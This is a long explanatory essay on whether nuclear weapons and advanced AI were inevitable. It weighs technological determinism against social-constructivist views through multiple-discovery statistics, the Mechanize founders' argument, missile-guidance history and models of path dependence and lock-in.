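# Technological determinism and the choice points in the development of nuclear weapons and advanced AI

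## What it means to say that a technology was bound to come

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic, or shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians often credit the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). Opposing views hold that people and institutions have more influence and could have chosen other technologies or none. The dispute matters more in practice for nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence than for most inventions, because leading builders of both have said they had no real option to stop.

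J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning, he told its scientists why he thought they had done the work, in a speech the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed the motives people had given: fear that the enemy would have the weapon first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that developing it in the United States was least likely to end in disaster. He accepted all of these, then said that the job had really been "an organic necessity" and that "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

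Eighty years later Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar claim about his own field in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote the essay to jar people and start a public debate about the risks.

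Oppenheimer's reason is mostly about what scientists are like, and Amodei's about what rivals will do. Both raise the same puzzle, because each person involved can say, perhaps truthfully, that refusing would have changed little, yet the technology exists only because those people did the work.

### Five questions

The phrase "was it inevitable?" covers at least five questions, and their answers can differ. Separating them resolves part of the puzzle. The electric light bulb illustrates this.

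- Does the technology come at all? Inventors had been passing current through wires and carbon rods since the 1840s. Once dynamos supplied cheap current and pumps could empty a glass globe of air, it is hard to imagine a twentieth century without the bulb.
- When does it come? The English chemist Joseph Swan worked on carbon filaments decades before he succeeded; the pumps of the day left too much air in the glass. Better pumps could have moved the date by years.
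- Who has it first? Swan in Newcastle and Thomas Edison in New Jersey both had working lamps by the end of 1879. It was close.
- In what form? Traditional British bulbs push in and twist, American ones screw in. Physics is indifferent.
- How do people use and control it? In the 1920s the big manufacturers formed a cartel and agreed to hold the life of a standard bulb to 1,000 hours. They could have competed to lengthen it.

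"The light bulb was inevitable" is probably true, but it answers only one of the five questions. People have long confused these questions. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas suggested that the steamboat was inevitable given the boat and the steam engine, and pointed to the many inventions that several people had made independently. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999), a survey of how society shapes technology, replies that supposed duplicates often prove importantly different when examined closely. This is a good objection to the claim that the steamboat's form was inevitable, but a much weaker objection to the claim that some steam-driven boat was coming.

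Oppenheimer and Amodei look different in this light too. In the same speech in which he said that scientists could not stop, Oppenheimer proposed an interim arrangement among nations: a joint atomic energy commission whose decisions heads of state could not review, an organised exchange of scientists, and no making of bombs. He thought the arrival of the weapon settled very little about its control. Amodei calls halting or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, yet a paragraph later he wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment. That would hold the autocracies back for a few years, and the democracies could spend the lead on building more carefully, under a common legal framework for their own companies. He treats the first question as closed, and the second, third and fifth as at least partly open. (He also says that American policymakers have largely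 rejected even these measures.)

### Two claims under one name

Technological determinism contains two claims, and a person can hold either without the other. The first is that technology develops outside society, by an internal logic in which each step follows from existing science and machines. The second is that technology then reshapes how people work, fight and govern themselves. MacKenzie and Wajcman think the first claim is mistaken and the second is partly true. The bomb and AI mainly raise the first claim, since the question is whether anyone could have directed their development.

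The claim about society comes in a hard and a soft version. Hard determinism holds that introducing a technology is enough to cause a social change. The standard example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. Stirrups let a rider strike with sword or lance without falling off, which made mounted shock combat possible. Such combat needed expensive horses, armour and training, and White argued that it therefore needed a feudal society, which gave land to an elite of warriors. But MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Among the Franks, other conditions were in place. Trade had declined, so land was the only reliable wealth, and rulers could sometimes seize land and hand it out.

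Soft determinism treats the stirrup as one cause among several. Technology influences society, but how much society changes also depends on other conditions. The political theorist Langdon Winner gives a nuclear example in which reliance on plutonium for energy might increase pressure for state surveillance to prevent theft, and so erode civil liberties. MacKenzie and Wajcman take this form of argument seriously but note that the forecast had not come true when they wrote. Uranium had remained plentiful, and the modest recycling of spent fuel had led to no such restrictions on civil liberties. This outcome is compatible with soft determinism, but a theory that allows for so many other conditions is also hard to disprove.

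Hard and soft determinism differ in strength. In a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber asked what people mean by "determinism". He found three accounts. On the norm-based ("normative") account, a society comes to judge everything by efficiency and productivity and stops debating its ends, so technology appears to run by itself. The law-like ("nomological") account is much stronger. It holds that, given the laws of nature and the present state of technology, history can follow only one course, whatever people want. On the unintended-consequences account, technologies have effects that nobody planned or controls.

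Bimber argues that only the law-like account should be called technological determinism. On the norm-based account, events are driven by people's values, which are not technology. Unintended consequences are not deterministic, and they follow from laws and wars as much as from machines. But he also finds the law-like account implausible as a theory of history, and he concludes that the debate would be clearer without the term. This is a fair clarification, but it leaves the most interesting claims without a name. People who say "others would have built it" usually believe that a great many courses of history lead to the same machine, and hardly any of them believe that only one course was possible.

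### Why the word is a reproach

Few scholars call themselves technological determinists. Historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products and open to democratic control, according to MIT Press's (1994) description of the Smith and Marx volume. MacKenzie and Wajcman also make a political argument against the idea that technology just changes by itself. If people accept it, they ask only how to adapt, and a large part of life drops out of public debate. Sally Wyatt (2008), in *Technological Determinism is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, argues that belief in an inevitable path lets everyone deny responsibility for the choices they make and ridicule those who challenge the direction.

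This should make a reader careful with builders' testimony. They may be right, and they know the field and the competition better than anyone, but they also have the most to gain from believing that their own part made no difference.

Outside the universities, this criticism has had little effect. The historian G. Pascal Zachary finds in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI treats it as a force that arrives from outside and needs "guardrails". His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the technology companies. Zachary also repeats Winner's complaint from about 25 years ago that scholars' talk of branching points and negotiation works well for reconstructing past choices but is nearly useless for the choices people face now.

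Belief in technological determinism can affect what gets built even if determinism is false. Zachary's example is the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and pointed to German interest in the metal. According to Zachary, the warning helped start the American project to outrun Germany, while the Germans never mounted a sustained effort. If enough people are convinced that a rival will build a technology, someone builds it, and it later looks inevitable.

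In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe noted that "determinism" is mostly a term critics use to dismiss other people's claims. He suggested using it instead for any claim that puts more weight on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. Determinism then becomes a matter of degree, and the degree may depend on scale. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years sees far more choices than one who compares civilisations over centuries. Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, military and economic competition. His definition is more useful because evidence can help answer how strong determinism is, over what period, and for which of the five questions.

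### What inevitability is not

Whether a technology was inevitable is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted it. Hardly anyone foresaw nuclear fission before chemists in Berlin discovered it by accident in December 1938, yet uranium had always been able to split, and some laboratory would have noticed sooner or later. A company's product launch next month may be predictable, but the board can still cancel it. A trend can look like a law of nature when it is regular only because people work hard to keep it so. Moore's law holds that the number of components on a leading microchip doubles in a fixed period, but MacKenzie and Wajcman record that the period was originally a year and later 18 months, and for decades chip makers planned their investments to keep up with it.

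Fatalism is the stronger doctrine that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. In *Just Say No to Tech Determinism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Edward Tenner reviews a book by the historian David Nye and describes Nye as trying to save readers from this kind of helplessness. Amodei predicts that developers and governments won't all stop. His argument is not strictly fatalist, because if they did all stop, there would be no powerful AI. His prediction could turn out false, or become false if their incentives change.

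In physics, determinism is the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. If that is true, the screw thread on the American light bulb was as fixed as the bulb itself, so the thesis cannot help anyone tell a robust outcome from a fragile one. Historians ask instead whether the outcome would have survived a modest change in what came before. That question makes sense even if the universe is random, because random events can add up to a predictable outcome. Nobody can say when a given radioactive atom will decay, but very nearly half the atoms in any visible lump will have decayed after one half-life.

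A counterfactual is a reasoned account of what would have happened if one thing had been different. An example is that if Swan had given up science in 1870, Edison's lamp would still have appeared on schedule. Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on a particular decision or event that could have gone otherwise. The existence of the light bulb has low contingency, while the shape of its cap is much more contingent. A choice point is a moment when identifiable people could have acted differently, changing the outcome for long enough to matter.

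Most disagreements will be about that last condition, for which historians and political scientists have tests. How long a delay must be to matter depends on which of the five questions is being asked. If a scientist's refusal delays a weapon by two years and a rival then builds it, the refusal did not change whether the weapon exists. But in the middle of a war, a two-year delay may determine who has the weapon first and whether anyone drops it on a city. Amodei's "nearly as fast" raises the same issue because "nearly" doesn't specify how long a delay would be.

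### Bombs and models, briefly

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium-235 or plutonium-239. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a large enough mass, squeezed together fast enough, the number of split nuclei doubles roughly every hundredth of a microsecond. Eighty doublings from a single nucleus give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, split nuclei. That is around half a kilogram of uranium, which releases the energy of some eight thousand tons of TNT in under a microsecond.

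A fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, instead joins the light nuclei of deuterium and tritium, which are forms of hydrogen. These nuclei repel each other and fuse only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, so designers use a fission explosion to ignite them. In 1949, before anyone had built one, people called it the superbomb. Some were attracted, and others horrified, by the fact that designers could keep adding fusion fuel, which allowed explosions hundreds of times larger than the one at Hiroshima.

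The main obstacle to building a fission bomb is obtaining the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the explosive chain reaction, rather than coming up with new ideas. Oppenheimer (1945), in *Address to the American Philosophical Society*, said that the work at Los Alamos had involved little fundamental discovery. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is heavier by just three neutrons, so a plant has to sort the atoms repeatedly by a mass difference of little more than 1%. The other route is to make plutonium from uranium-238 in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Either route requires an industry, and most of the money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went into building one. Oppenheimer told his colleagues that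 bombs would be no real drain on the economy of any strong nation, but that applies only to nations strong enough to build such an industry.

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training begins with the network predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Further training rewards the network for solving problems and following instructions.

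None of the individual steps is difficult; there are just a great many of them. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of text fragments. Take a round-number example with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments. That comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them, if the work divides perfectly, need a little over 17 days. Amodei can therefore call the recipe "incredibly simple" and still regard chips and the machines that make them as the thing to withhold from a rival.

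Both technologies depend on an expensive physical input that a government can try to restrict. The similarity is weaker once the first bomb or model has been built, because each additional bomb needs its own plutonium, while a trained model is a file that anyone with a copy can run on far fewer chips than its training took.

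## The view that the path of technology is fixed

*Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), is one of the clearest and most cautious statements of this view. Heilbroner started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand mill gives a society the feudal lord and the steam mill gives it the industrial capitalist. He first asked why the steam mill came after the hand mill, and answered that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He argued that no society can reach the steam mill without passing through the hand mill, or nuclear power without living through electricity.

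Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies, so he offered three suggestive pieces of evidence. First, several people often make the same invention at about the same time, as if they were working along one frontier of knowledge. Second, technology makes no great leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example, or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Third, progress seemed predictable in outline, since he thought many scientists would be willing to say roughly what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years, though not to give a timetable.

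He explained this pattern by the limits of what people know and what their industries can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine but struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder, and steam power on an industrial scale had to wait for machine tools. Many industries have to change together before a new technology works, and the capital for this accumulates slowly.

All this is good evidence that technologies appear in a certain order, but weaker evidence that any particular technology has to appear. If steam engines need accurate cylinders, the cylinders come first, but a society with accurate cylinders may still never build a steam engine. Predictability is also weak evidence of inevitability, since a predictable outcome may still be avoidable.

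Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and admitted that very little was known about why some do. He also gave an example of social conditions directing technology. Inventors introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system took root in neither country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He thought determinism was a problem specific to one historical period, in which markets and science had released technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary, which implies that the path could become less fixed as those means developed.

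### A conjecture about the end of the path

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* and other publications. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease.

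The conjecture applies only if research continues, so a war that ended all research for good would not refute it. Nor would a ban that held for 300 years, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The conjecture is also about capabilities, so it allows for many different machines, developed in many different orders. A government could therefore accept the whole conjecture and still try to delay a weapon until it had a defence.

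### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much bolder claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the barriers only delay it. Their argument goes like this:

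1. Every invention depends on earlier ones. The telescope needed ground lenses, and electric lighting needed a supply of electricity. Nobody designed this "tech tree" of dependencies, so inventors discover it as they go.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly and often more than once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the world now uses to smelt aluminium. The founders add a recent case. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia they infer that enough computing power to train GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI, first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.
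3. Societies that never met arrive at the same things. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. The founders infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. Attempts to prevent a technology therefore fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to pay off, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.
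5. AI that does whole jobs, rather than assisting workers, offers an advantage of this kind. Someone will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

The founders begin with a claim about the whole course of civilisation and end with a narrower one about technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI start-up, Workshop Labs, noticed this in *Technocalvinism*. He thinks the argument is unfalsifiable, because whenever people forgo a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage can't have been decisive. He is mostly right, though the founders could make it falsifiable by naming the decisive technologies in advance. They have done this for AI that does whole jobs, but they haven't given a date, so their prediction can't be proved wrong in any particular year.

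Drago also uses the founders' energy example against them. Wind and solar power couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments had subsidised them for years, and he says they now can. So whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people decided to pay for earlier, though the founders treat it as a fact about the technology.

The Aztec comparison is the weakest part of their case. The founders list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. But Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys and had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but used no carts on them. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Inca had llamas but loaded goods on their backs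 instead of having them pull carts.

A determinist might answer that a handcart isn't worth much in that terrain, and may well be right. But then the efficient solution depends on the local animals and landscape, and societies with different surroundings needn't end up with the same machines. Even if these two societies were on the same path, it made an enormous difference which was further along. In 1519 only one of them had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and two years later the Aztec capital fell.

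### Counting multiple discoveries

Heilbroner and the Mechanize founders both cite as evidence multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 examples in 1922. Kelly (2010) reports that they extended their argument about the steamboat to the electric railway, which at least six men claimed credit for inventing. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260 cases by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later found 1,434.

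Merton concluded from his list that discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples" and that the ones made only once are what need explaining (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). The words "in principle" make this claim hard to test, because if only one person made a discovery, Merton could say that others working on it heard the news before they finished.

A list of examples shows that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that also count the discoveries nobody duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model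 in one database, 2.9% of proteins had independent teams working on them. The rate is far lower for American patents, at about 0.02%, based on 1,329 disputes over who invented first and some 6.3 million successful applications.

Clancy then estimates how soon someone else would make a discovery that its author abandoned. If the chance is 2–3% a year and stays constant, most abandoned discoveries (54% to 67%) would still not have been made after 20 years.

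Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined around 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* he reports that 105 of them (55%) involved some kind of effort by more than one inventor, and that in 72 cases (38%) more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The rates changed little between decades or between kinds of invention. The 55% figure is generous, because it includes plausible descriptions of inventions that nobody could have built at the time. For example, Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, when the materials for a working one almost certainly didn't exist.

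### What chance alone would produce

Even a 55% rate is weaker evidence for inevitability than it sounds. The argument for this is usually credited to the historian of science Derek de Solla Price and to Simonton, who considers chance the primary cause of scientific creativity.

Suppose 1,000 discoveries are within reach, and 1,000 researchers each pick one at random and succeed. That is one discoverer per discovery on average, but some discoveries will attract several people and others none. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution very closely:

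P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here P(k) is the share of discoveries that exactly k people make, and λ is the average number of discoverers. With λ = 1, about 368 of the 1,000 discoveries are never made, 368 are made by one person, and 264 are made by two or more. By coincidence, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) also gives 264 as the size of Merton's collection. A historian in this imaginary world could compile a list as long as Merton's and never notice that over a third of the possible discoveries had not been made.

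| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

Historians can observe only the last column, the share of known discoveries that are multiples. If 95% of possible discoveries are made, about 84% of the known ones should be multiples. Potter's figures of 38% and 55% correspond to averages of about 0.9 and 1.4 discoverers per invention. At those averages, the world would miss roughly two-fifths and a quarter of comparable inventions, respectively.

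These are not estimates of how much technology is missing. Rivals stop when they hear that someone has succeeded, so the record understates how many would have succeeded too. A discovery that one generation misses can still be made by the next. The model also wrongly assumes that every discovery is equally attractive.

Li and colleagues tested the Poisson pattern on a much larger scale. They took 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that later researchers tended to cite instead of the work those papers built on. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. The number of multiples had a long tail instead of following a Poisson distribution, because a few predecessors had far more successors than would be expected by chance. The same was true of Merton's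 and Simonton's cases and the protein data.

The three researchers still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. Their data can't establish this, because all four collections contain only discoveries that somebody made. Some of the multiples are also doubtful. The researchers count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory. But the long tail is informative, because it is consistent with some ideas attracting far more searchers than others.

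In a slightly changed model, nine in ten discoveries attract an average of 0.5 discoverers each, and the rest attract an average of 5.5. The overall average is still 1. The world now misses 55% of all discoveries but only 0.4% of the popular ones.

Clancy's evidence points the same way. The protein group that attracted the most work had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance that someone else makes an important discovery is 10% rather than 2–3%, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to 12%. He concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is robust and the branches and twigs are not. The fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance nobody sees beforehand. (Potter is less worried about these, since his list includes several and the rate of multiples is still high, but he calls this weak evidence.)

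The First World War provided something closer to an experiment, because it cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its partners. Clancy describes a study that compared the titles of their papers and found that the two sides' topics grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities. The American Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy's picture predicts this kind of divergence for the branches, but the divergence doesn't show that either side would have missed something everyone was looking for.

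Potter has also tried to measure the delay between when inventions became possible and when they appeared. In a later piece, quoted at length in the newsletter (Roughly) Daily, he asked the AI model Claude when each of 166 inventions first became possible. All 60 inventions after 1900 appeared within 50 years of the date they became straightforward, and three-quarters of them within ten. Thirty inventions were delayed by more than a century, 29 of them from before 1900. The safety pin, for example, apparently could have come much earlier, but nobody thought of it. Potter describes the dates as an AI's best guess, and the list again omits inventions that were never made. Still, this is the best support here for a determinist who limits the claim to important inventions in the modern world and allows for an error of a few decades.

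### Where the critics and the determinists part

Ilija Lichkovski objects that a handful of people and moments have most of the influence on history, so small differences can change its course. A much-discussed example is from September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm.

Petrov's decision may have mattered more than almost any other of the century, but it affected whether missiles would be used, not whether anyone would invent them. A determinist about inventions can accept everything Lichkovski says about people like Petrov, except where a decision ends research altogether, and Bostrom's condition already covers that. *Human agency at stake*, a reply to Lichkovski, takes roughly this position. It accepts that humanity will reach full automation unless a catastrophe intervenes, and regards the length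 of any detour as a matter of chance. Cornelius Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, but the first known submarine attack came only in 1776. The paper leaves open who owns the machines and who benefits.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Kulveit raises a different objection. He grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but says the Mechanize founders ignore the possibility that this could change. A civilisation that could act deliberately would be able to choose its path of technological development. This objection goes deeper, because the founders' historical cases all come from a world of poorly coordinated states. It is also speculative, because someone would have to build the means of coordination before the technologies it was meant to govern, and one commenter in the same discussion sees almost no chance of that.

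Kulveit also suspects that the founders came up with clever reasons for what they already wanted to do. Perhaps they did, but their motives don't determine whether the argument is sound.

A determinist can also fear the outcome. Another commenter under Kulveit's post argues that ordinary people gained decent treatment when firearms made mass armies valuable, and will lose it when AI weapons make those armies useless. Money could have a similar effect. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens, and one that lives on the output of machines might need them even less. Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders, answered in the discussion that automation would create enough wealth for welfare payments, dividends and charity to support everyone. That is a claim about how people will share the wealth, which the tech tree does not determine.

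The founders' own recommendation depends on timing. Barnett wants to accelerate AI because earlier medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives, so he can't also treat delay as unimportant. A later arrival could save lives too, if people used the extra time to make the technology safer. Delays can be long. Silk production did eventually spread west from China, as a determinist would expect, but one commenter estimates that China prevented this for at least three hundred years, from about 100 BCE until some time between 200 and 600 CE.

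## The view that people and institutions shape technology

The evidence for a fixed path comes mostly from lists of inventions, which record what appeared and when. Sociologists and historians who study a single technology closely usually find several designs that might have worked, and disagreement about what counted as working. Social constructivism is the view that one design wins because certain groups wanted it and had the power to settle the disagreement.

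In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to make this case. Athletic young men of the 1870s and 1880s liked the high-wheeler, which had an enormous front wheel, because it was fast and rather dangerous. Many women and older riders avoided it because of the danger. When the air-filled tyre arrived in 1888, its makers offered it as a solution to vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre was funny. After riders on air tyres started winning races, racers came to see the tyre as a way to go faster.

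Donald MacKenzie says readers should ask of any winning design, "Best for whom?" In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) points out that the question matters even when everyone seems to agree on what they want. Weapons laboratories, code breakers and weather bureaus all wanted fast supercomputers, but they meant slightly different things by "fast".

The historian David Noble studied how people and institutions shaped the automation of factory tools. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of notes on his study, describes two methods. In 1946–47 General Electric invented a machine that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them. In the rival method, numerical control, a programmer describes the part mathematically and the description is converted into cutting commands. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) backed numerical control. The military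 spent $62 million on developing it, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Noble thought managers liked it because it moved control of the work from the shop floor to the office. That motive is hard to prove, since the Air Force also wanted aircraft parts with curves that were very hard to cut by hand. Cheap computers later made numerical control a good buy for small firms too, so perhaps it would have prevailed anyway, although General Electric's method never received comparable funding.

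### Missile accuracy

MacKenzie's main study is *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance that draws on many interviews with the people who built and bought it. He picked a hard case for a constructivist, because the improvement in missile accuracy looks very much like a trend that nobody chose. The typical error of an American intercontinental missile fell from a few kilometres around 1960 to about a hundred metres in the 1980s.

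Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Whether a smaller circle is worth paying for depends on the target. Against a concrete missile silo, a warhead's effectiveness varies roughly as

Y^(2/3) / CEP²

where Y is the explosive yield. Halving the error therefore does as much as making the explosion eight times larger. Against a city, the same improvement is worth very little.

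The Air Force wanted to hit military targets, including silos, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT kept supplying it with better guidance. The guidance system for the MX missile existed before anyone had chosen that missile for development. The Navy regarded its submarine missiles as a way to threaten cities and opposed making them more accurate. The two services had the same enemy and worked with the same physics, but they disagreed about whether greater accuracy was an improvement.

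Engineers also had a choice of guidance methods. They could steer a missile by radio from the ground, by sighting on stars, or by inertial guidance, which needs no outside signal. In an inertial system, gyroscopes track direction, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer works out the missile's position from these measurements. In the late 1940s the physicist George Gamow argued that this could not work over long distances, because an accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from the vehicle's own acceleration. Draper's group answered by flying an inertial system across the United States in 1953. MacKenzie concluded that "changing people's perceptions and gathering resources" had been at least as important as equations and blueprints. Once inertial guidance was established, it improved steadily and predictably, which he called "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Laboratories promised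 the next increase in accuracy, their sponsors paid for it, and the laboratories used the result to justify their next promise.

Much of this happened in committees. In a passage that Beauman (2020) reprints, MacKenzie compares nuclear politics to office politics, which is "intricate, devious, and boring" to an outsider. He thinks this is one reason people prefer grander explanations.

The accuracy figures were open to dispute. In *Reading Response*, Loukissas (2006) highlights MacKenzie's question of whether there are technical facts beneath the politics. American crews tested their missiles by firing them from California into the Pacific, never along the real route over the North Pole to the Soviet Union. Critics could therefore argue that gravity and weather on that route would cause errors the tests had missed. MacKenzie concedes that people cannot shape the material world at will, and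 a missile that lands ten kilometres from its target is inaccurate by any definition.

The best objection comes from the physicist Dietrich Schroeer, in a 1994 American Physical Society page of book reviews titled *The Green Fuse* after the first book reviewed. Schroeer accepts that there was no single natural path and that institutions can resist. But he argues that the chance to make missiles more accurate, by whichever method, put tremendous pressure on everyone involved, and that the more "sweet and beautiful" a technology is, the harder it is to refuse. The Navy's own missiles became more capable despite its opposition. A small error in direction causes a larger miss at longer range, so the Navy needed better instruments to extend its missiles' range without making them less accurate.

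Having several routes to a technology counts against a fixed path, but it also makes it more likely that someone will get there. In 1990 the US Navy deployed Trident II, which could threaten missile silos. But for most of the three decades before that, American submarines carried missiles that could not, and Soviet planners had less reason to fear a surprise attack from the sea. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) borrows the military historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. People open the door by inventing something, and then other people decide whether to go through. The Navy's long delay affected when accurate missiles arrived and how they were used more than whether they arrived.

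### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who wrote about electric power networks, thought that constructivists were right about young technological systems and determinists about large ones. In his chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?*, he described systems as gaining momentum as they grow. A young system consists of a few engineers, a prototype and an investor, and almost anyone with money can redirect it. Once a system has factories, loans, trained staff, university courses and favorable regulations, society does more of the adapting.

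Hughes's best example is the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it built huge plants that combined hydrogen with nitrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. When the war ended, the company still had the equipment and the engineers, who looked for other uses for high-pressure hydrogen. They made methanol and then petrol from coal. By 1933 its successor, IG Farben, had spent a fortune on synthetic petrol, which cost far more than imported oil. It needed a customer willing to pay the higher price, and that December it signed an agreement with the new Nazi government.

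Chemistry did not require that agreement, and IG Farben could have written off the money. American car makers, who had at least as much momentum, changed course in the 1970s under pressure from oil prices and pollution law. Hughes's idea is that people can redirect a large system, but doing so becomes more expensive every year.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change, and by the time people know, it has become hard to change.

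### How an early lead can decide the winner

Economists have a more exact version of this idea. Path dependence means that early events, even small ones, limit which options remain attractive later. Lock-in occurs when a technology keeps its lead because so many people already use it, whether or not it is the best. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the standard model.

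Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or B for good. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies improve with use, because engineers learn from experience and users benefit from having company. Say that a person who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8, and that each earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. If A already has a users and B has b, this person compares

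10 + 0.5a with 8 + 0.5b

and switches to B when b − a is greater than (10 − 8) / 0.5, which is 4. The people who prefer B switch to A under the same condition in reverse.

As long as neither technology leads by more than four users, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead changes at random, like a running count of coin tosses. Once one technology leads by five, everyone who follows picks it whatever their taste. Chance therefore decides the winner, after 25 users on average with these numbers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* notes that Arthur proved one technology must eventually win, and that the same people arriving in a different order can produce a different winner.

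Unlike the randomness in a lump of radioactive atoms, the randomness in Arthur's market may not average out. Arthur called this property "non-ergodicity" in an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

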